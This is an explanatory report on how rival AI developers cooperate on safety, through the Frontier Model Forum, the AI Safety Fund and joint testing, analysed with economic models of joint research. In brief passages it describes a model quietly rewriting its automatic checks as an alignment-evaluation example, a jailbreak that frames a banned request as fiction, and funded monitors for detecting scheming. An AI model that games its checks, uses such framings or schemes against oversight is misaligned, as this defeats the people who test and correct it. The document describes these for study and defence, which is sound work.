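# Safety cooperation between rival AI developers, tested against the economics of joint research

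## Which AI companies cooperate on safety, and in what ways?

Safety cooperation between AI developers is work that competing companies do together to keep their models from causing serious harm. A person might use a model to design a weapon or break into a network, or a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. The companies share money, test results, warnings and technical standards while competing for the same customers. Most are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since the 1980s, economists have studied similar cooperation in other industries to work out when rival firms gain from sharing research.

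### The firms and their rivalry

Seven companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, a unit of Google's parent Alphabet, makes Gemini, and Meta makes the Llama models and a personal agent, Muse. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and rely heavily on other firms' models (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, merged with SpaceX and then took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

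In late 2026 these companies compete hardest for businesses that pay for coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, OpenAI has cut prices to undercut Anthropic in this market while defending its lead among consumers against Google and Meta. The companies also need capital for computing power. Anthropic alone raised $107 billion from its IPO and the accompanying private share sale, by Pejic's count.

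The rivals have financial and commercial ties to one another, though. Google and Microsoft were among the investors that agreed to buy non-voting Anthropic shares in a $26 billion placement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI supplies models to Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool. OpenAI moved to end that contract in August 2026 because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, then signed a new one in December with stricter rules on using its models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Such ties complicate any economic analysis. In the simplest models of joint research, firms own no part of each other, but a company that owns part of a rival gets back some of what it gives away when it helps that rival.

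### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the cooperation takes place through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in a joint statement on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists those six firms as members, but not xAI.

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such a body pays no income tax on its dues, but it serves the common interests of an industry and is not a charity. US law allows it to lobby, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it does not, and its members' fees fund its work. It does answer government requests for comment, and it testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, according to the Frontier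 Model Forum's *Publications*. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. An executive director, Chris Meserole, leads it under a board on which each member firm has one seat. Four of the six board members at the end of 2025 held posts in policy or public affairs, which fits a body that drafts common positions at least as well as one that does laboratory research.

The FMF's three mandates are to identify best practices and help develop standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information on these subjects. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the full text of the founders' 2023 announcement, set out a wider programme, with a fourth objective of supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection. It also named research topics for the FMF to coordinate,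 including mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to check).

The work has since focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, on the security of the models, and on the written frameworks in which each developer sets out what it will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. By the end of July 2026, the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, most of them on these subjects. Work on the older research topics has continued, and a January 2026 brief covers monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

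To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it meets three conditions, according to the forum's *Membership*. It must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record of safety work, including a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to taking part in the forum's activities and to funding the forum's safety efforts for at least three years.

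The FMF has loosened its definition of a frontier model. In 2023 its founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excluded every existing model. The FMF now requires only that a model outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A new model in December 2026 therefore has to beat only those already in wide use in December 2025, so a company several months behind the leaders can still qualify.

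### Six kinds of arrangement

The arrangements between the companies fall into six kinds, according to what the companies put in. Each has at least one dated example:

- Pooled money: in late 2023 the FMF's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund (AISF) to pay for outside research.
- Mutual testing: in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models.
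- Exchange of warnings: in March 2025 the FMF's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.
- Joint papers: in July 2025 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning.
- Common benchmarks and standards: in late 2026 the FMF put a shared scale for rating attacks on model safeguards out for comment until 21 December.
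- Joint public commitments: in November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside several governments.

These forms of cooperation overlap. Pooled money from the AISF paid for a common benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The companies involved also vary. Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, but both had signed a separate accord with the White House, as had SpaceX, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

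In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards organisation without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The FMF already has a mandate to support standards, so if SAFA launches, three of the FMF's four founders would belong to two bodies with overlapping tasks.

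### Terms from economics

A spillover is the part of one firm's research result that benefits other firms without payment. Economists call this share the spillover rate, β, which runs from 0 (nothing reaches the rival) to 1 (everything does). Suppose a developer finds a way to train its model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, and publishes the method but keeps the training data private. A rival can copy the method but still has to build its own training data. If the method accounts for half of the result's value, β is 0.5.

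A research joint venture is an agreement between firms to share research results, research effort or both while still competing in their product market. For example, two carmakers might develop a cleaner exhaust system together and then sell rival cars.

Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Suppose an industry has four developers and a common research fund, and every $1 million in the fund produces findings worth $0.5 million to each developer that can use them. If all four pay in $1 million, each receives findings worth $2 million and is $1 million better off. If one of them keeps its money, the fund shrinks to $3 million and the findings are worth $1.5 million to each developer, so the one that paid nothing is $1.5 million better off instead of $1 million. The remaining three have the same incentive to stop paying, and then the remaining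 two, until nobody pays, although all four would have been better off if everyone had.

The outcome changes if the fund can withhold its findings from developers that do not pay. The findings are then a club good, a shared benefit that can be limited to members. A developer that leaves the group of four now loses its net gain of $1 million, so it stays.

The four also form a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A coalition of only three would not be stable, because the fourth would gain $1 million by joining. It could join under open membership, which admits any qualifying firm, but under exclusive membership the other three could refuse it. They might have reason to refuse, because the example leaves out that the four sell competing products, and a member can lose customers when shared findings help a rival.

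The FMF's issue briefs are a public good, since anyone can read them, including a developer that has never paid a fee. The warnings that members exchange under the 2025 agreement are closer to a club good because they go, at least at first, to the firms that signed it.

### Terms from AI safety

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against its developer's or user's intentions. For example, a tester might ask a model to fix a program until it passes a set of automatic checks, then see whether the model fixed the program or quietly rewrote the checks.

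A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model may refuse to write a program that steals passwords, then write it when the user presents the request as a scene in a thriller. Some jailbreaks matter much more than others, and the FMF has drafted a scale to rate them. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The score for added abilities counts most, and a jailbreak that lets someone flood a website with traffic can score zero on it because black-market services already sell such attacks.

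Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, often to copy its abilities cheaply. A company could put a million questions to a leading model, collect the answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. This is an unwanted spillover for the leading model's developer, because the product itself leaks. Frontier developers can therefore gain when safety findings reach their rivals, but they lose when capabilities do. The FMF has addressed both kinds of spillover, through its agreement on warnings and a February 2026 issue brief on adversarial distillation.

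### Three things that "cooperation" can mean

People use the word for three different agreements: to share research results, to fix how much research each firm does, and to slow the development of more capable models. A little notation keeps them apart. Let developers A and B carry out x_A and x_B units of safety research. The research that A can use is then

X_A = x_A + β · x_B

and the same holds for B with the letters exchanged. If A does 10 units, B does 6 and β is 0.25, A can use 11.5 units and B can use 8.5.

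Joint papers, mutual tests and exchanges of warnings are all ways of sharing results, which raises β. With full sharing (β = 1), both developers can use 16 units if they keep doing as much research as before. They may do less, because a firm that can use its rival's findings has less reason to produce its own.

An agreement on how much research each firm does changes x_A and x_B but not β. If B promises to match A's 10 units, each can use 12.5. AI developers have made few such promises. The FMF's three-year funding rule covers members' contributions to the common body, not the research in their own laboratories. The White House accord comes closer. According to The Standard, its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets a minimum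 for one part of each company's safety work, but it sets no research budget, and the companies made the promise to a government rather than to each other.

An agreement to slow development concerns how fast the companies improve the product they sell, not β or the amount of safety research. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, so that researchers could better understand the threats. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. Lehane spoke of coordination on safety rather than a slowdown, and publicly supporting the essay doesn't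 commit anyone to slowing down. The Paris call does contain a pledge to shut systems down when something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit the pace of development before a failure.

The law may treat the three agreements differently. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the companies to coordinate on safety, but two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed a narrow exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption covers sharing information, so it might not protect rivals that agreed to release new models more slowly.

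## What does economic theory predict about rivals that share research?

An agreement to share findings and an agreement on how much research each firm does can have opposite effects. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) explains why, using a model of two firms that sell the same product and do research to lower the cost of making it. The model leaves out most of what is unusual about AI, but it gives an exact condition under which rivals do more research when they plan it together.

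### Two firms that compete and do research

Call the firms 1 and 2. If together they sell a quantity Q, the price is

P = a − bQ

Customers buy nothing at a price of a, and the price falls by b for each extra unit on sale. Each unit costs firm 1

A − x_1 − βx_2

to make. Here A is the unit cost before any research, x_1 is firm 1's own research, and βx_2 is the spillover from firm 2's. The same holds for firm 2 with the numbers exchanged. A firm pays γx²/2 for x units of research, so twice as much research costs four times as much.

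The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards, when each knows both firms' costs. Economists solve such a model from the end. With the research done, each firm picks the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, and firm 1 ends up producing

q_1 = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_1 + (2β − 1)x_2] / 3b

The last term is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. Each unit of research cuts firm 1's cost by β, but it also cuts firm 2's cost by a full unit, which makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. In this model, a firm's output depends twice as much on its own cost as on its rival's, so the net effect on firm 1 is 2β − 1. When firm 2 does more research, firm 1 loses sales if β = 0.2 (a net effect of −0.6) and gains sales if β = 0.8 (+0.6).

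A firm that chooses its research alone counts only the effect on its own profit, which depends on 2 − β. If both firms choose this way, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Now let the firms choose their research jointly, to make their combined profit as large as possible, while they still compete for customers. Each unit of research then also counts for what it does to the other firm, 2β − 1. Adding that to 2 − β gives 1 + β, and the solution becomes

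x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint planning increases research if 1 + β > 2 − β, or equivalently if β > 1/2. When β is below 1/2, a firm's research hurts its rival on balance by taking away sales, so two firms that plan together do less of it. When β is above 1/2, the research helps the rival, and a firm planning alone does too little because nobody pays it for that help.

The table shows each firm's results for a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, first when the firms choose their research separately and then when they choose it jointly.

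| β | Research (alone / jointly) | Total cost reduction, x(1 + β) (alone / jointly) | Price (alone / jointly) | Profit per firm (alone / jointly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 / 15.9 | 31.6 / 19.0 | 112.3 / 120.6 | 1,231 / 1,323 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 111.1 / 111.1 | 1,481 / 1,481 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 / 31.3 | 31.6 / 56.3 | 112.3 / 95.8 | 1,616 / 1,736 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 / 40.0 | 28.6 / 80.0 | 114.3 / 80.0 | 1,633 / 2,000 |

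Joint planning never lowers the firms' profit, since they could always choose the amounts they would have chosen alone. It can hurt customers, though. At a spillover rate of β = 0.2, joint planning reduces research and raises the price. Customers do worse if the firms also use their research agreement to fix output. At β = 0.8, each firm would then do 37.8 units of research, more than in any other case at that rate, but together they would sell only 84 units instead of 104.

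### Sharing results without agreeing on effort

So far, β has been something the firms cannot change. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) instead consider firms that form a research joint venture and share what they find. If the members share findings but still compete in how much research they do, the venture reduces technological progress and raises prices compared with independent research. A venture whose members also agree on how much research to do gives the highest combined benefit to consumers and producers when firms compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases when they compete on price.

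In the two-firm example, sharing more research can leave both firms with smaller cost reductions. If β starts at 0.2 and the firms agree to share everything, β rises to 1 and every unit of research lowers both firms' costs in full. But because each firm can rely on the other's research, each cuts its own from 26.3 to 14.3. Each firm's total cost reduction then falls from 31.6 to 28.6. If the firms also agree on how much research to do, it reaches 80.

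How much progress firms lose by sharing everything depends on how much of their research already leaked. When each firm chooses its research effort independently, the total cost reduction is 28.6 at β = 0 (full secrecy), rises to 33.3 at β = 0.5, and falls back to 28.6 at β = 1 (full sharing). In this example, two firms that move from full secrecy to full sharing lose no progress, but firms whose results already partly leaked do.

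The firms benefit from the arrangement in either case. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 increases each firm's profit from 1,231 to 1,633, mostly because each spends less on research. Rivals can therefore have a good commercial reason to set up a sharing scheme that slows progress, and an outsider can infer little from the scheme's existence about whether its members are doing more research.

They would earn even more, 2,000 each, if they also agreed to do 40 units of research. But each would want to cheat. If firm 2 keeps its promise, firm 1 earns the most by doing only 17.5 units, which raises its own profit to 2,450 and cuts firm 2's to 1,156. A firm that expects to deal with the same rival for years may keep its word, since cheating earns an extra 450 once and puts at risk the extra 367 that cooperation earns in every later round. That risk deters firm 1 only if firm 2 can find out how much research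 firm 1 did.

Rivals can also keep up their research effort by splitting the cost. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied firms that agree before the research begins to share both its costs and its results. The online notes *Katz (1986)* (2016) show algebraically that when members share all results and split the total cost equally, they do the amount of research that is best for the group. In the example, each firm would pay half of the other's research costs. A unit of research then costs the firm that does it only half as much, and each firm chooses 40 units without having promised any particular amount. Katz found that if firms share results but not costs, innovation falls, even though each piece of research benefits more firms.

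Through the AI Safety Fund, companies share the cost of research done by outsiders, but not the cost of research in their own laboratories. The theory therefore predicts that the fund does nothing to stop a company from cutting its own safety work when it can read its rivals' published research.

### Basic research and close rivals

Katz also found that agreements including every firm in an industry tend to benefit society when the firms compete only weakly in selling products, when results spill over even without an agreement, when the firms can share most of what they find, and when the agreement covers basic research rather than product development. Firms won't necessarily want to cooperate under these conditions, but some of the same reasons apply to their choice.

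Joint planning is more likely to increase research when rivalry is weak. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, explained that when competition is intense, customers get most of the benefit of lower costs because rivals cut their prices. Research that improves every firm's product then earns the industry little. The closer the competitors, the more they gain by agreeing to do less research, unless spillovers are large enough to outweigh this. If all research spills over to rivals, joint planning increases research as long as a success raises the industry's total profit.

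The results of basic research are hard to keep secret. In a correction to their original article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that generic, precompetitive research tends to spill over more than the development of a specific product. They added that the spillover rate β also depends on the product and on the contract between the firms, with β = 1 corresponding to something like a shared laboratory. In AI, a new way to read a model's internal computations is closer to generic research, while a filter that one company has tuned on its own users' conversations is closer to product development and probably has a much lower β.

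This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic should be wary of helping each other improve coding agents, since they compete hardest there. They have less to lose by publishing work on the general behaviour of AI models. Two companies with different strengths may also gain more from joint work than two that know the same things. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI developers and argues that coordination can reduce risk more than separate improvements at each company.

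Membership in a research agreement depends on who can use the results, and coalition-formation models assume that firms are tempted to free-ride on published findings. Katz and Ordover noted that firms might instead want an agreement in order to slow technical progress, a motive outsiders should watch for. Such firms would want as many members as possible, because any firm left outside could keep innovating and take their customers.

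### How safety research differs

In the two-firm model, research makes a product cheaper to supply. Some safety work does the same. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot built on another company's model. The chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Extra safety training makes such mistakes rarer, so it lowers the agency's cost of doing business much as a better production method would.

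Each agency's own training benefits only that agency, so the spillover rate is zero. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. The two-firm model shows the same pattern. At β = 0, each firm does 28.6 units of research when it works alone and 12.5 when the two cooperate. For this type of safety, an agreement between the agencies on spending could make their chatbots less safe.

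The developer that supplies the AI model is in a different position because, in the main version of Tsoy's economic model, accidents do not hurt its own reputation. Its safety training benefits all of its customers, but it gains only through the access fees it negotiates. Those fees may not cover the full value of the extra safety, so it may spend too little. Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes.

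The prediction changes when one company's accident can harm all the others. If one developer's model helped someone spread a dangerous virus, governments might restrict every developer's models. A firm could then benefit from its rival's safety research even if it learned none of the findings. In the example at β = 0.2, one more unit of firm 2's research reduces firm 1's profit by about 17.5. If that unit also reduced firm 1's expected loss from an industry-wide accident by more than 17.5, firm 1 would want firm 2 to do more. Shared danger therefore means that joint planning can raise research even when β is 1/2 or lower.

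Sharing research also gives each firm a reason to leave the work to others, because its rivals get part of the gains from its own research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with the high fixed cost of starting new lines of work, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. One remedy it considers is requiring AI companies to insure through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. All the companies would have to pay in, and the mutual would have a reason to fund research that lowers claims. This would in effect force the companies into a joint venture on safety.

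Other safety methods directly improve the product. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to stop harmful replies, but this training also makes models better at following instructions, which customers pay for. A developer that gives such a method away helps its rivals sell. The resulting loss of customers, which also makes firms hold back at low spillover rates, can outweigh the benefit of a safer industry. Outsiders also have trouble telling safety work from capability work, which makes it easier for a company to keep a valuable method private or to count ordinary product work as safety research.

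Safety research requires computing power as well as researchers' salaries. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. Moving more into safety means either slower progress or worse service. A higher γ in the two-firm model would represent this opportunity cost, which is likely to be highest for a company in a close race.

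### Racing and shared danger

Several recent papers start with the race between developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one would destroy the value of all three. A developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of the prize, but takes into account only its own third of the extra danger.

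Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period. If all three developers follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% per month of delay is enough. A racing developer requires about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. In the baseline, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6% chance.

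These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research. The direction of the results is more useful than the exact numbers. With two developers instead of three, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and with four, each puts in the maximum of 95%, so new competitors can make the race harder to slow.

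In the model, companies may also lose part of the benefit of better safety research by moving faster. If shared findings made a month of safety work 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer AI systems make speed less risky, so each developer raises its capability share from 50% to 61% and the chance falls only to 66%. Similarly, requiring every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power pushes the capability share up to 75%, though the chance of catastrophe still falls to 53.6%. Most of the benefit remains in both cases, but an agreement on safety alone does not slow the race.

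If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Kamien and colleagues count slower progress as the drawback of sharing research without an agreement on effort. It is a benefit, however, when progress itself is dangerous. Companies still have a strong commercial reason not to share their findings, and Gan notes that actual releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

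Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about safety progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, while at levels in between either outcome can last. Faster safety progress makes holding back easier to sustain, because a firm that stays level with the threshold can then move faster. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research mainly makes racing less dangerous. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in practice, and whether sharing safety research reduces risk depends heavily on the answer.

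Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A firm's position in the race may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind makes players more likely to develop unsafely. In a simplified version of its game, where players always develop safely or always unsafely, unsafe development is the only stable outcome if it carries less than a 51.5% chance of disaster. Above 92.1%, only safe development is stable, and between those thresholds both are. The thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but they show that even a very large shared danger may not be enough to make rivals careful.

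The race models don't explain how much safety research developers choose to do. Gan's race holds each developer's safety effort fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises regardless of what the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise takes the rate of safety learning as given. These models are therefore more useful for predicting whether companies will slow down than how much they will contribute to joint research. The older models are better for predicting contributions, but they omit shared danger and the overlap between safety and capability research, which need to be added.

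### Five predictions

If the economics of joint research describes AI developers well, their records should show the following:

- Scale: the companies will put much less money into pooled safety research than they spend on safety research of their own.
- Content: they will share warnings, tests and basic findings more readily than methods that also improve their products.
- Effort: they will agree to share results more often than they agree on how much safety research each will do.
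- Membership: capable developers will be more likely to stay out of groups whose results anyone can use than out of groups that keep the benefits for members.
- Reciprocity: a company will share more with rivals that share in return, and will cut back when a rival stops.

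## How much money have the companies pooled?

Since October 2023 the AI Safety Fund has collected about $12 million from four companies and several philanthropists to pay researchers outside the companies. The companies also pay membership dues to the FMF, which had operating revenue of about $5 million over its first two fiscal years. Both sums are small for firms of this size, though the reason is less clear.

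### The fund's history

The FMF launched the fund on 25 October 2023 with more than $10 million in commitments, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The corporate donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later lists name Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, in place of Schmidt. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund under the name Meridian Prime, so the companies did not hand out the grants themselves.

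The first round paid $4 million to 12 recipients. The fund approached researchers it had picked instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). The fund planned to name the recipients that July, and the Forum posted an update on the grants in November.

*AI Safety Fund (AISF) Grants 2025 (up to $500,000)* (Ogar, 2024) lists a deadline of 20 January 2025 and a maximum grant of $500,000 for the fund's second round. The fund accepted 11 of more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum puts the total awarded at more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000, so most recipients must have received close to the maximum. It dates the awards to November 2025, ten months after the deadline.

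Meridian had announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over the fund. Many grantees test the models of companies that sit on the FMF's board, so those companies now oversee the organization that pays their testers. The FMF's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous review of the proposals but does not name the reviewers.

### What remains

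The two rounds add up to $9.2 million, which would leave $2.8 million of the $12 million before any administrative costs. But the FMF's executive director wrote in the same annual report that the organisation had allocated more than $10 million through the fund, which would leave less than $2 million. The report does not explain the difference, which could come from administrative costs or projects outside the two rounds.

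In late August 2026, the web page for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund still listed only two grant rounds. It showed no grants made in 2026 and didn't give the fund's balance. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. That sounds like a plan to use up what is left, and the page doesn't mention collecting more money from members.

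### Who paid

Outsiders can't work out how much of the money came from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* combined corporate and philanthropic commitments in one figure, and the later donor lists give names without amounts. The companies' average contribution must be below $3 million, because it would be $3 million if they had supplied the whole $12 million, and philanthropists gave some of it.

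Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors. The December 2025 lists and the August 2026 page credit only the FMF's founding members. Both companies joined the FMF after the launch and may never have been asked to contribute.

The companies pay membership dues to the FMF. The FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq, lists exactly $2,000,000 in dues. It also shows $500,000 still owed to the FMF at the end of June 2024. Each company may pay a flat fee of $500,000 a year, though this is only an inference. Four founders paying that fee would produce the $2 million, six members would produce the $3 million that the FMF reported for its 2025 fiscal year, and the amount owed would be one company's fee.

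If it is right and the fee stays the same, the six members will pay the FMF as much in four years as all the donors have put into the fund. The dues mostly support coordination. In its first year the FMF spent $1,026,420, including $401,888 on staff, $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. Its programmes were issue briefs and working groups. It made no grants, so the fund's first round of grants did not pass through its accounts. Almost half of the dues remained unspent, probably because the FMF had only just started hiring. Its director arrived in October 2023 and the next employee in March 2024.

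### What the grants bought

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of what a grant can produce. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the questions and had experts check them. The questions concern troubleshooting because many virus experiments fail for practical reasons that textbooks leave out, and a person who cannot work out what went wrong may never succeed. They include original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to interpret pictures as well as text. For example, a question might show cells under a microscope and ask why they had not become infected.

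The questions cover methods that could serve medicine or a weapons programme, and access is limited. Safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety may use the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Access depends on a user's purpose, not on paying into the fund, so a safety team at a company that gave nothing can use the test on the same terms as one at Google. The test is therefore close to a public good among developers, though the general public cannot see it.

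A second grant, to Nemesys Insights, paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models give dangerous help with bacteria. The FMF described this work as complete in June 2025. Six months later, the prompts still had not been reviewed to determine whether publishing them would be dangerous. The fund had promised in 2024 to make its research public, but some of its most relevant work on biological weapons may never be fully public.

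Both organisations won grants again in the second round. SecureBio's grant is for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Other grants went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting disguised protein threats, to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for measuring the cyber risks of agents that operate a computer, and to Apollo Research for monitors meant to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. These monitors are to use only the model's visible behaviour, not its internal computations.

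Most of these projects measure or detect danger. Few would make a model more attractive to customers, which fits the prediction that rivals share tests more readily than methods that improve their products. However, the fund's rules also favored such projects. It was set up partly to support independent evaluations, and in 2024 it said it would pay only for research on models already in use. A company that wants to study a model before release has to do that work itself or arrange access separately.

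The FMF has also directly funded a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices do biological work, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. One group could use a leading model and the other only the internet, and both attempted the same multi-step procedure at the second of four biosafety levels. Such research is expensive, and every developer can use it because it tests whether a high score on written questions translates into success in the laboratory.

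### How the pool compares with the companies' own work

In the 26 months from its launch to the announcement of the second round, the fund awarded $9.2 million, or about $4.2 million a year. If one safety researcher costs a company $500,000 a year in pay and computing power, which is probably too low for the leading developers, the grants would have paid for eight or nine researchers.

A founder's contribution of $3 million over 26 months is about $1.4 million a year, and dues of $500,000 bring the total to $1.9 million. Under the same assumption, that is the cost of four researchers. Any founder with a safety team of five already spends more on its own research than on the pool, and all four founders have much larger teams. The prediction about scale is therefore correct by a wide margin, even without exact figures for their safety budgets.

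The fund is even smaller relative to the companies' capital. Including the philanthropists' money, it equals 0.011% of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised around its IPO.

Such ratios are poor measures of how seriously a company takes safety, and so are ratios to capital spending, the money that goes into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Most of that equipment serves customers, and it lasts for years, while a grant pays for one project. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses, and when a developer rents computing power, the cost of the equipment appears in the cloud company's accounts. If a company doubled its spending on data centres and kept its safety research the same, the ratio would halve, even though the virology questions cost the same to write whatever the size of the model that answers them.

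The staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety research would be a better denominator, but the total would depend heavily on what the company counted. Including the work of training models on people's ratings, which also improves the product, could make a safety budget many times larger.

### Free-riding or a preference for in-house research

Free-riding would produce a small pool, since companies can use results such as the virology test without paying. But a company might also contribute little because research in its own laboratory is worth more to it. Its staff can work on unreleased models there, and some of what they learn improves the product.

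If the companies are free-riding, they would all be better off if they all paid more into the fund, but this isn't true if they prefer in-house work. The table uses an invented example with four companies to show what a company gets from spending $1 million on in-house research or on the fund. In-house research is worth $1.2 million to the company that does it. Each $1 million in the fund is worth $0.5 million to every company in the free-riding case, and $0.2 million in the case where they prefer in-house work, because outside research is less useful to them.

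| | In-house | In the fund, when no other company pays | In the fund, when all four pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Preference for in-house research | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Under either explanation, a company acting alone would keep its money out of the fund, so the fund's size can't show whether companies are free-riding or prefer their own research. A matching pledge could distinguish the two. If each company promised, say, $10 million on condition that the other three did the same, companies that had been free-riding would accept, because $2.0 million is more than $1.2 million, while companies that preferred their own research would still refuse.

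Another test would be to share the results only with those who pay. This would raise contributions only if free-riding had kept them down. The FMF offers a rough version of this test. Amazon and Meta pay for membership, which gives them access to working groups and exchanges of warnings, but they are not among the named donors to a fund whose results they can use without donating. That looks like free-riding, but the comparison is weak because members must pay dues and the fund's donors had committed their money before Amazon and Meta joined.

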